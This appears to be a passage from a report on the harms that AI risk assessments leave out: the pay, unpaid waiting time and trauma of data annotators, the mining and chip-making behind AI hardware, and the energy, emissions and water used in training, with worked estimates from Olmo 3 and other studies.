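The most distressing job is probably reading or watching violent and sexual material to train a filter to recognise it. A former content moderator quoted in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* read up to 700 such texts a day. Content moderators remove posts from social media and annotators label material for a model, but both jobs involve much the same material and often go to the same contractors. Much of the evidence on psychological harm comes from moderators.

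### From the developer to the worker

A developer that needs 50,000 answers ranked often pays a vendor to find people to do it. Some vendors, such as Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, employ office staff. Others, such as Outlier, post the tasks on an online platform, where self-employed people pick them up.

There may be further layers of subcontracting. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, supplies Google with raters, who judge the quality of search results and AI answers. It employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that this makes the staffing firms bid against each other on labour costs. As a result, raters who do the same job have different employers and different holiday pay, and some get no paid time off, even when they are ill.

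In a March 2026 study, SOMO counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI, according to Tech Policy Press's *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them, and Amazon alone uses 18.

The vendors depend on these clients far more than the clients depend on any one vendor. In one example from SOMO, one technology company accounted for 48% of a vendor's profits. The client can set a price and a deadline and leave the vendor to work out what wage that allows. If the vendor asks for more, the client can go elsewhere. Dias reports that Google ended its contract with Appen, another large vendor, after US workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. This doesn't prove that the demand was the reason, but workers at other vendors could easily think so.

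Amazon told SOMO that it works with its suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen replied that it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and gives workers access to counselling.

The chain also hides who the work is for. Platforms often advertise projects under nicknames and leave out the client's name, and workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements before they start. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since tasks can reveal what they plan to release. But annotators who don't know the client can't complain to it, and few outsiders can complain on their behalf because developers rarely disclose which vendors they use.

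GIZ (2026), the German development agency, found that many data workers in Asia and Africa have short contracts or contracts for tiny amounts of work, and lack written terms of employment. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), content moderators used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to obtain information about their own working arrangements. The same study found outsourcing centres that do this kind of work in 43 of 55 African countries.

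### Pay and unpaid time

Weidinger and colleagues referred readers to the work of Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who published *Ghost Work* in 2019. According to Just Tech, a programme of the US Social Science Research Council, the title is their term for the undervalued human labour behind websites and apps that seem automatic. People do this work from anywhere in the world, one short task at a time. The book predates ChatGPT by three years, so it can't cover the workers who now write and rank chatbots' answers.

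In the best-known case from the ChatGPT period, TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. They worked for Sama, which has since faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and psychological harm, according to Koebler (2026) in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

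Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 22% had at some time been homeless because they couldn't afford housing. Many also spent hours on work that earned them nothing:

| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| wait at their computers for tasks at least three hours a week | 66% |
| wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
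| receive pay while no tasks are available | 30% |
| receive no pay for training | 26% |
| receive no pay for the tests that qualify them for tasks | 53% |
| have had a suspension from work | 31% |

Waiting lowers the real wage:

effective wage = hourly wage × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker who earns the median wage of $15 an hour for the median 29 paid hours a week, and also waits eight unpaid hours, effectively earns $11.76 an hour. Kirn Gill, a rater at Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. With 29 paid hours a week at that rate, one unpaid hour would lower the effective wage to $13.53, below the minimum. Only 22 respondents had worked out their effective wage, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the legal minimum for some period.

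These percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks. The form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed supporting organisations "working to build worker power" as one of its aims. Participation was voluntary, and workers with a grievance had more reason to respond than those who were content.

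A survey can greatly overstate how common a problem is if workers who have the problem are more likely to respond. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 workers had a problem, and that 4% of those 2,000 answered the survey, compared with 1% of the other 8,000. The researchers would receive 80 answers from each group and would report a rate of 50%, when the true rate was 20%.

The survey could also understate harm. Only people who had done data work within the previous six months could take part, which excluded anyone the work had driven out a year earlier. Others may have kept quiet because of a non-disclosure agreement. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent, with the share of independent contractors given as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and low wages occur at many vendors in a rich country, but its percentages can't reliably be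 applied to the whole industry.

Surveys that cover more countries tend to mix annotation with other online jobs. Fairwork, the Oxford project whose principles Solaiman and colleagues recommend, surveyed over 750 online gig workers in about 100 countries. According to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*, 31% had gone unpaid for some of their work and 38% had been paid late. Some of the respondents were probably designers or translators.

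Studies of annotators alone are smaller. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, where economic collapse left people with few alternatives. Dawn reports that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan now living in Colombia, works for five platforms at between 5 and 25 US cents per task. It also reports that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI says its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. Both statements could be true if the company calculates its hourly rates from expected task times that are much too short, but only its records could show whether it does.

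### Psychological harm

Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. In a second job he exchanged sexual messages with strangers while posing as an AI companion. After some months he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and could no longer be intimate with his wife, he told Koebler. His account is detailed and he gave it under his own name, but it can't show how much of the damage came from annotation because he was doing both disturbing jobs at once.

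American workers describe similar material. One Telus worker saw videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, and feared that opting out would mean having no tasks. Of the 160 people in the US survey, 70% had received a consent form for sensitive content from their employer, and 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign it. 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, 22% could get therapy online, and 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. The published results don't include diagnoses, so they can't show how common illness is among these workers.

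In the largest group of cases, more than 140 people who moderated Facebook posts at Sama's site in Nairobi have sued Meta and Sama in a Kenyan court, alleging PTSD, anxiety and depression, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*. The allegations concern moderation, but they are relevant to annotation because reading a description of child abuse is unlikely to be less harmful when the task is to label it for a model than when it is to remove it from a website.

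Scale AI also faces lawsuits in the United States, some from workers who say it exposed them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards. Their examples include having to talk with a chatbot about how to poison someone. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases, but said it always warns workers about such topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

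None of this shows how many annotators fall ill, or how much exposure makes them ill. To find out, researchers would have to assess annotators with a standard clinical questionnaire before they start and again some months later, and do the same with people in equally low-paid and insecure jobs who see nothing disturbing. Without that second group, they couldn't tell the effect of the material from the effect of poverty and fear of dismissal. Many vendors could provide both groups quite easily, since they also have annotators who label street scenes or shopping queries.

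### The expert tier, and what workers value

As models improve, developers need people who can judge answers in chemistry, law or less common languages, and pay much more for their work. Outlier has advertised work for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour. Some rates are $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which covers brokers such as Mercor and Surge that supply bankers, lawyers and journalists to AI developers.

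Not all annotation is badly paid, but even the best-paid work is often insecure. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that the terms of gig work are spreading to doctors and lawyers. In the US survey, a worker with a doctorate said that vendors had recruited experts in biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else. A former Outlier worker lost access to the platform for three months, with no pay and no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in.

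Respondents to the US survey also valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay for these reasons if pay and conditions improved. About a third (34%) reported a disability. For someone with long COVID or a small child, the realistic alternative may be no job at all. Fairwork (2025) notes in its assessment of Sama that the Kenyan government's AI strategy presents these jobs as a remedy for youth unemployment.

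These benefits don't require the harms that come with them. An annotator can work from home whether or not the vendor pays for waiting time. When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked which benefits people wanted, 63% chose paid "wellness time" and 51% chose better health insurance, neither of which would make the hours less flexible. Only 35% asked for the right to opt out of sensitive content, perhaps because most respondents could already do so or move to another project.

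### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual Outlier workers in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, though this doesn't mean that Scale AI tracked all of them.

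*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes three allegations in the complaints. The first is that advertising and analytics software on Outlier sends details about workers to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The second is that workers have to submit images of their faces to a company called Persona for repeated identity checks. The third is that Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for their own data. The French complaint also alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and typing.

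Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the company says that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public.

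Consent will probably be a difficult point. Outlier has a separate tool that captures a worker's screen about once a minute on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI's notice for that tool doesn't rely on consent as its legal basis. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then can't do paid sessions on those projects. The notice doesn't cover the advertising trackers in noyb's complaints, which regulators will have to consider separately.

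The complaints matter for the scope of risk assessments even if noyb loses. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy has a risk area for private information that a model leaks or infers. An assessor using it would record a privacy harm if a chatbot revealed a user's browsing history to Facebook, but would have no category for it if the platform that trained the chatbot revealed an annotator's.

### Organising in Kenya and elsewhere

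Data workers have begun to press for changes themselves. Kanyugi and Asia are officers of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which had about 800 members in October 2025. The association campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It also planned a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms.

In the United States, raters for Google won their first pay rise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. A year later, staff at the consultancy Accenture who work on Google projects negotiated a contract that guarantees remote work and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements.

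European workers have formed works councils, the elected staff bodies of German labour law, at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. Content moderators in Spain have gone on strike. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that in late November 2026 more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, which hopes to connect such workers' groups across countries and hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

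These groups are still tiny compared with the 900,000 people that noyb attributes to Outlier alone. People who work alone at home, under agreements not to discuss their work, find it hard to meet. When they win concessions from a vendor, the client can move its business to another one. But the groups have produced much of the available evidence. The US survey came from a union, and in the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in six countries researched their own workplaces. Their results are testimony rather than data from a representative sample, but few outside researchers could have gained the same access.

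### When bad conditions reach the user

An operation-only assessment can detect one consequence of bad working conditions, a worse model. Dias found Brazilians who fact-checked 40 posts an hour for Meta through Appen. They earned $3.50 for a completed hour, and often nothing. Some asked ChatGPT for the answers. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours.

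If poor working conditions lead annotators to make mistakes, the model may become less accurate, and evaluators may notice the errors when they test it. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to treat annotators well, and better instructions and longer deadlines would probably help both users and workers. But tests of the model can miss harm to annotators, because someone who earns $2 an hour and has nightmares from the work may still produce excellent labels.

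### A toxicity filter

To build a toxicity filter, a developer collects passages of text and has annotators mark each one as toxic or harmless. A small model learns from those marks to estimate how likely a new passage is to be toxic. The developer then blocks any chatbot answer that scores above a chosen limit.

A hypothetical chatbot gives a million answers a month, of which 10,000 are toxic. Its filter catches 90% of those, so users see 9,000 fewer toxic answers a month. Real filters also block some harmless text, as Weidinger and colleagues warn, but this hypothetical one doesn't. An assessor who covers only the chatbot's operation will record a pure gain in safety.

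An assessment that included the annotators would count their exposure to toxic text. If the developer needed 100,000 labelled passages, half of them toxic, and had three people read each one so it could compare their answers, there would be 300,000 readings. If 20 annotators shared the work equally, each would read 15,000 passages, 7,500 of them toxic. At 700 passages a day, the rate the former moderator in the Brookings article described, this would take each annotator about a month.

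The filter may still be worth having. After 17 months it has spared users more toxic passages than the annotators read, and on a service with a hundred times as many users it would reach that point in less than a week. But a count of passages doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Most users would have seen one toxic answer and closed the window, whereas each annotator read thousands in a row and couldn't stop without losing pay.

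In any case, the developer has more options than building the filter in this way or not building it. It could limit annotators to 200 passages a day, hire 70 of them so as to finish in the same month, and pay them $15 an hour:

| | No limit, 20 annotators | Daily limit, 70 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers blocked each month | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Passages per annotator per day | 700 | 200 |
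| Toxic passages per annotator in total | 7,500 | about 2,100 |
| Hourly wage | $2 | $15 |
| Total wages, for eight-hour days | about $6,900 | $180,000 |

The second filter costs 26 times as much in wages, but $180,000 is less than a tenth of one per cent of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build a leading system. It exposes more people, with 70 reading 2,100 toxic passages each instead of 20 reading 7,500. The larger group will probably suffer less, because its members read fewer toxic passages a day and earn a higher wage, but nobody can be sure without better health studies.

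An operation-only assessment gives both filters the same score, so the only difference the manager choosing between them sees is that the first is cheaper. The developer could also have an existing model label most of the passages and ask people to check only the doubtful ones. Even if this cut the human readings from 300,000 to 30,000, the developer would get no credit for it in the assessment.

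## What leaving out hardware supply chains omits

The 2021 scope statement also left out the people who mine copper for AI chips or work in the plants that etch them. Researchers have since learned a good deal about the emissions from making this hardware, but they know less about the metals and toxic waste involved, and least about the workers.

### Mining and refining

In their December 2025 assessment, Schön and colleagues list the metals in a server and the damage that mining and refining them causes. Manufacturers keep the exact composition of AI servers secret, so the figures are for an ordinary server weighing 15.8 kilograms:

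| Metal | Grams per server | Documented damage |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 1,420 | Forest clearance for mines; caustic "red mud" from refining |
| Copper | 1,000 | Acid drainage; heavy metals and radioactive material in soil and water |
| Tin | 60 | Barren soil; in Indonesia's Bangka Belitung islands, a disturbed seabed and dying coral |
| Tungsten | 10 | Acidic drainage from waste heaps |
| Rare earths | 0.7 to 5 | Toxic and radioactive refining waste |
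| Gold | 1.2 | Deforestation; mercury and cyanide pollution |
| Tantalum | 0.3 | In the Democratic Republic of Congo, deforestation, landslides and radioactive substances in water |

A server contains barely a gram of gold, but small-scale gold mining releases more than 1,000 tonnes of mercury a year. The EU also classifies tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold as conflict minerals, because mining them can finance human rights abuses in unstable regions.

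The evidence for these harms is strong, but nearly all of it concerns mines that also supply phones, cars or jewellery. AI servers need more copper and aluminium than ordinary ones, for liquid cooling and heavier wiring, so AI must add somewhat to the harm. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of Portuguese-language models, estimates that ten real training runs together used up 307 grams of copper and 4.5 grams of tin. Leading developers train far larger models, but even a million times as much copper would be about 300 tonnes, and the world's mines produce more than 20 million tonnes a year. AI training therefore probably accounts for only a small share of the damage from copper mining. Comparable figures for tantalum or rare earths would be more useful, since the world produces much less of them.

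### Chip plants

A chip plant prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon in more than 1,000 steps, using about 300 chemicals. Some of these are PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which don't break down, and most of the PFAS that the plant doesn't use up stay in its wastewater. According to figures that Schön and colleagues collected, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, withdrew 105 billion litres of water in 2022 and discharged 71 billion litres of wastewater with contaminants such as hydrofluoric acid. TSMC has since begun to use reclaimed water for some of its advanced chips. The 2022 totals cover chips of every kind, and AI's share is unknown.

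Factory workers handle these chemicals before any reach a river. In 2018 Samsung, which makes memory for AI chips, apologised to people who had developed leukaemia and other illnesses after working in its chip and display factories, and agreed to compensate them. The causes of individual cases remained in dispute. The workers fell ill before the AI boom, so their cases are evidence about the chip and display industry rather than the effects of AI demand.

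AI's effect is easiest to see in electricity use. Greenpeace estimates that the electricity used to make AI chips rose by more than 350% between 2023 and 2024. It reached nearly 984 gigawatt-hours, according to The Star's *Soaring demand for AI chips fuels power usage* (2025). Taipei Times (2025) gives Greenpeace's figures for the resulting emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
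|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 41,200 | 185,700 |
| South Korea | 58,000 | 135,900 |
| World | 99,200 | 453,600 |

In Greenpeace's figures, Taiwan and South Korea account for all emissions from making AI chips in 2023, but other countries account for 132,000 tonnes in 2024. Either plants elsewhere had started making AI chips or Greenpeace had widened its count. Emissions in Taiwan and South Korea alone still more than tripled between the two years.

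Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and the study behind its figures relied on industry reports and market analyses, as Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) note in *More than Carbon*. Estimates made this way could be wrong about the level but still right about a rise this steep.

The amount is about a quarter of one per cent of the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres of all kinds used in 2024, but it is drawn from a few power grids that still rely heavily on fossil fuels. In *The environmental cost behind NVIDIA's rise as world's biggest AI chipmaker*, Greenpeace expects Taiwan's total electricity demand to grow by 12–13% by 2030, largely because of chip-making, though not all of that chip-making is for AI.

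### From memory to data centre

Making a board with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type used in many AI servers, emits 1,312 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*. Memory causes 42% of this, the main processors and other chips 25%, cooling parts 18%, and final assembly 8.6%. The study, which an outside reviewer checked, leaves out the rest of the server, as well as use and disposal.

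Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), all Google employees, studied five of the company's AI chips, called TPUs, in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*. Manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled between two recent generations, mainly because Google tripled the memory in the computer that controls the chips.

Neither study covers the working conditions of the people who assemble the boards and servers.

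Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that works out at nearly 3,800 tonnes of emissions for constructing a typical data centre. The building may last 20 years and house several generations of machines, so Schneider and colleagues assign only 59 to 218 kilograms of construction emissions to each TPU, or 15–20% of everything emitted in making it. The largest sites also cover several square kilometres of land. AI's contribution to data centre construction is clearer than its contribution to mining, because AI is driving much of the current expansion of data centres.

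### Disposal

Generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030, according to a study Schön and colleagues cite. Even the upper figure averages about half a million tonnes a year, less than 1% of the 62 million tonnes the world now discards annually. Formal recycling schemes collected only 22% of the world's electronic waste in 2022, and the rest may end up in dumps or informal workshops.

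Operators often retire servers before they wear out, and some destroy them to protect the data. One European waste company reported that 81% of the mass of the servers it collects is reused or recycled. But that is probably mostly bulk metals, because separating out scarce metals by hand is seldom profitable.

The databases used in life-cycle assessments leave out illegal and informal disposal. Even so, Falk and colleagues estimate that disposal accounts for about 35% of one chip's toxicity to freshwater life. They warn that the data are poor and that the true impact is probably higher.

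### Beyond carbon

Falk and colleagues took apart broken Nvidia A100s, the chips most developers used for training before the H100. They dissolved the packaging of some components in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, and ground up parts of the card to identify the metals in them. From this they estimated 16 kinds of environmental impact for a whole training run. They expressed most of these as the number of people whose yearly share of the planet's limits the run would use up.

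For GPT-4, the results include:

| Impact | Share from manufacturing | People's yearly shares |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | under 3% | 11,522 |
| Cancer-causing toxicity | 94.5% | 708 |
| Depletion of metals and minerals | 71.2% | 678 |

Manufacturing matters more than anything else for toxicity and metals, but an assessor who looked only at carbon could reasonably conclude that it hardly matters. Within manufacturing, the chip and its memory cause 82% of the carbon emissions, while the heat sink, a block of nearly pure copper that keeps the chip cool, accounts for 91% of the cancer-causing toxicity.

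By the measure in the last column, GPT-4's climate impact was 16 times as large as its cancer-causing toxicity, which gives some support to people who concentrate on carbon. But greenhouse gases spread around the world, whereas toxic waste stays largely near mines and factories. The toxicity figure would be the same whether a few people were harmed severely or a million slightly, and it doesn't show who was harmed.

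The last column could be very inaccurate because the number of chip-hours GPT-4 needed comes from unofficial sources, but the percentages don't depend on that number. Using a second database changed the estimate of the chip's manufacturing emissions by around 50%. Analysing the actual metals changed the carbon estimate by less than 2% but raised the estimate for metal depletion by a third.

ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, which the French environment agency published in May 2026, estimates embodied emissions of 60 to 150 kilograms for each of eight graphics cards. Embodied emissions are the greenhouse gases from making hardware and, in these studies, disposing of it. The result agrees with Falk and colleagues' 141 kilograms for the A100, but it isn't independent confirmation, because ADEME helped to fund their work and some researchers took part in both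 studies.

### Bigger chips, cheaper computation

In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimated the manufacturing impacts of 174 Nvidia cards released between 2013 and 2024. For each card, they added the impact of the main chip, based on its area, the impact of the memory, based on its amount, and a fixed amount for everything else. Estimated emissions rose from about 50 to about 200 kilograms per card.

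Their model probably exaggerates this rise because it assumes that a square centimetre of memory always holds the same amount of data. It attributes 176 kilograms to the H100's memory, compared with the 68 implied by Nvidia's study. Estimated metal depletion per card stayed almost flat, but this was almost inevitable because nearly all of it comes from the fixed amount.

Nvidia's own figures show the same trend for carbon. According to Climatiq, an emissions database, making a board with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips emits 2,274 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, 73% more than making the H100 board. Because the newer board does much more computation, Nvidia calculates that embodied emissions per unit of computation fell by 24%.

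A developer that performed the same computation on the newer chips would therefore cause less harm, but the industry has bought many more of them. Morand and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI cards rose from about 200,000 in early 2022 to more than a million by the end of 2024. They estimate that making the cards for the year up to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes, with a range from 430,000 to just over a million.

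### Dividing a server among its jobs

The earlier example divided the servers' emissions by time but ignored any hours they stood idle. With those included, the formula for a training run is:

run's share = server's embodied emissions × server-hours in the run ÷ (lifetime hours × utilisation)

Utilisation here means the fraction of a server's life spent running jobs. In the earlier cost formula, it meant the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reached.

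*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) uses this approach for its authors' own models. It assumes that making an eight-chip server emits 3,700 kilograms and that the server lasts four years. Suppose a run occupies 1,250 such servers for 100 days, which comes to 3 million server-hours. With constant use, each server works for 35,040 hours in its lifetime:

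3,700 kg × 3,000,000 ÷ 35,040 ≈ 317 tonnes

Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

| Utilisation | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 422 tonnes | 317 tonnes | 211 tonnes |
| 75% | 563 tonnes | 422 tonnes | 282 tonnes |
| 50% | 845 tonnes | 634 tonnes | 422 tonnes |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, for the same run on the same servers. The lifetimes are plausible. Falk and colleagues assume three years, based on records of chips in large computing clusters, and Schneider and colleagues assume six. Using Nvidia's figure of 1,312 kilograms would reduce the 317 tonnes to 112, but only because Nvidia's figure covers the board and not the whole server.

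Estimates for BLOOM, an openly documented model trained in France, show how much of the disagreement can come from such assumptions. The original assessment put the embodied emissions of the chips used in training at 3.6 tonnes, based on a six-year life and 85% utilisation. Falk and colleagues arrived at 5.8 tonnes, based on a three-year life and 100% utilisation. With the same assumptions, the two estimates are nearly equal.

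An assessor should therefore publish the assumed lifetime and utilisation along with the result. A company can also reduce the harm by keeping its servers longer and using them more fully, since it then needs to buy fewer. This has a limit, because chips that run hot all the time may fail sooner.

### The part that belongs to operation

Making the 1,250 servers in the example emitted 4,625 tonnes, of which 317 tonnes, or 7%, are attributed to the training run. The other 4,308 tonnes are attributed to the rest of the servers' four years of use. If the developer used half of that remaining time to answer users' requests, 2,154 tonnes would be attributed to operation, almost seven times the training run's share. Weidinger and colleagues excluded hardware supply chains as a training matter, so they also left out the manufacturing emissions attributable to operation.

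The share of manufacturing emissions assigned to each useful hour may even be higher in operation than in training. A training cluster can run almost without a break, but user demand rises and falls, so servers that answer requests may spend more time idle, leaving fewer useful hours over which to spread those emissions.

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* counts both uses together. Embodied emissions make up about 10% of a TPU's lifetime total, or roughly 25% if Google gets credit for the carbon-free electricity it buys. An assessment that counted only electricity from operation would therefore miss about 10% to 25% of the emissions. The omitted share would grow with cleaner power. If 90% of the electricity for Google's data centres were carbon-free, matched hour by hour on each grid, embodied emissions would make up about 60% of one recent TPU's total.

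Some researchers already count these emissions as part of operation. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) spreads the emissions from GPT-4's training and hardware over the queries that users send. A company's annual report is less helpful for this, because corporate accounting rules assign all the emissions from making a server to the year the company buys it. The report will therefore overstate the emissions from a developer's current computing if the developer is expanding quickly, and understate them if it has stopped buying servers.

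### Two meanings of supply chain risk

Many documents on AI risk use "supply chain" in a sense that often leaves out these harms, which can make the harms seem covered when they are not. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) define the supply chain as everything that contributes to an AI system's output. They sort it into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and want organisations to know who supplies each part.

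Their example is a program that summarises meetings, which might garble its summary of a doctor's conversation with a patient if its model learned medicine from outdated textbooks. The supply chain here is a source of risk to the people who rely on the summary. Hopkins and colleagues likewise describe AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tools, with chip makers among the providers of infrastructure, although they count environmental effects among the harms.

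Supply chain risk can mean a threat to the people who depend on the chips, or harm to workers and the environment during production. The same company can appear in assessments of both for unrelated reasons. Sheh and Geappen mention Nvidia's dependence on TSMC because an interruption there could cut off the supply of chips. A tampered chip that leaks a customer's data is also a risk of this first kind. An assessment of harm during production would cover TSMC's wastewater and its workers. It would also cover the death of a miner producing metal for a flawless chip, which an assessment of threats to chip users would leave out.

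The term "bill of materials" has two meanings. Falk and colleagues use it for a list of the physical parts in a graphics card. In AI security, it usually means a list of datasets, models and software, so a developer could publish a complete one without mentioning the copper or other materials in its hardware.

Work on preventing chip tampering and work on labour and environmental harms could still help each other. Sheh and Geappen compare their proposal to food labelling, which lets a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient back through its suppliers. Food labels can also certify how a farmer grew the ingredient. A developer that traces its chips to particular plants to rule out tampering will already know some of the plants it needs to ask about working conditions and waste.

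## What leaving out training energy, emissions and water omits

The 2021 scope statement also excluded the environmental harms of training. This is easier to justify than excluding annotators and hardware, because Weidinger and colleagues expected models to use more energy in operation than in training. Researchers can now test that expectation, since electricity is much easier to measure than psychological harm or toxic waste.

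### From chip-hours to emissions

The calculation starts with chip-hours, which are the number of chips in a run multiplied by the hours they work:

energy = chip-hours × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the AI chips. Building overhead covers cooling and power conversion, and is the data-centre efficiency ratio described earlier. Carbon intensity is how much greenhouse gas power stations emit per kilowatt-hour.

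The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published every input for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give the figures, which work out as follows for the pretraining of the larger model:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1,050,287 chip-hours × 0.649 kilowatts | 682 megawatt-hours |
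| With the rest of the servers | × 1.74 | 1,186 megawatt-hours |
| With the building | × 1.2 | 1,423 megawatt-hours |
| Emissions | × 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour | 472 tonnes |
| Water | × 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour | 1.8 million litres |

The electricity would supply about 135 average American homes for a year. The institute measured how much power its chips drew several times a second. Its data-centre company and electricity supplier provided the figures for building overhead and carbon intensity. The server overhead is the weakest input because it is a general estimate from Epoch AI. Without it, the total would fall to 818 megawatt-hours.

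Water consumption has two parts:

water = energy × (litres per kilowatt-hour at the data centre + litres per kilowatt-hour at the power station)

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. Many power stations lose water when they cool steam, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it too. The Texas data centre that trained Olmo 3 recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop, so the institute counts no water consumption there and attributes all 1.8 million litres to generating the electricity.

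The amount of water used to train a model depends heavily on the site. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* reports that the institute trained an earlier 7-billion-parameter model in Texas using 157 megawatt-hours of electricity and 202,000 litres of water. The institute trained an earlier 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa, where generating a kilowatt-hour consumes 3.1 litres of water. The Iowa run used 46% more electricity than the Texas run but more than four times as much water.

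### Counting more than the final run

The early estimates are hard to compare because they covered different things. In 2019 Emma Strubell and two co-authors published one of the first studies of the energy used to train language models. Schön and colleagues cite it for its comparison between a training run and a flight across the United States. In 2021 David Patterson and co-authors published the estimate of 552 tonnes for GPT-3. The 2022 study of BLOOM also counted hardware manufacturing and the power the computers drew while idle.

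Meta's reports on its Llama models gave emissions for the final training runs but not for the experiments that preceded them. The reports assumed that every chip drew its maximum power throughout. In 2025, the Allen Institute published the first estimate of the energy used in such experiments for a language model. Its development work used 459 megawatt-hours, about half the 913 used by its final runs.

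For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs were by far the largest item:

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, all models | 647 tonnes | 15% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 tonnes | 65% |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 tonnes | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 tonnes | 4% |
| Total | 4,251 tonnes | 100% |

The whole project consumed about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of energy and 15.9 million litres of water. Reporting only the 472 tonnes emitted in pretraining the larger model would leave out about 89% of the project's emissions. The figure for artificial data is less certain than the others. The institute generated this data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but the published total matches a calculation that uses the carbon intensity and overheads of the Texas site.

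Morrison and colleagues write that development grew from about 50% of computing in the 2025 study to 82%. This understates the change, because the 50% is development as a percentage of the final training runs alone. Development's share of the energy used by both rose from a third to about 81%.

They attribute the growth to the number of stages in modern training. Each stage has its own data and settings, so developers need to run new experiments for each. Experiments took 68.5% of the chip-hours devoted to pretraining and more than 90% at every later stage.

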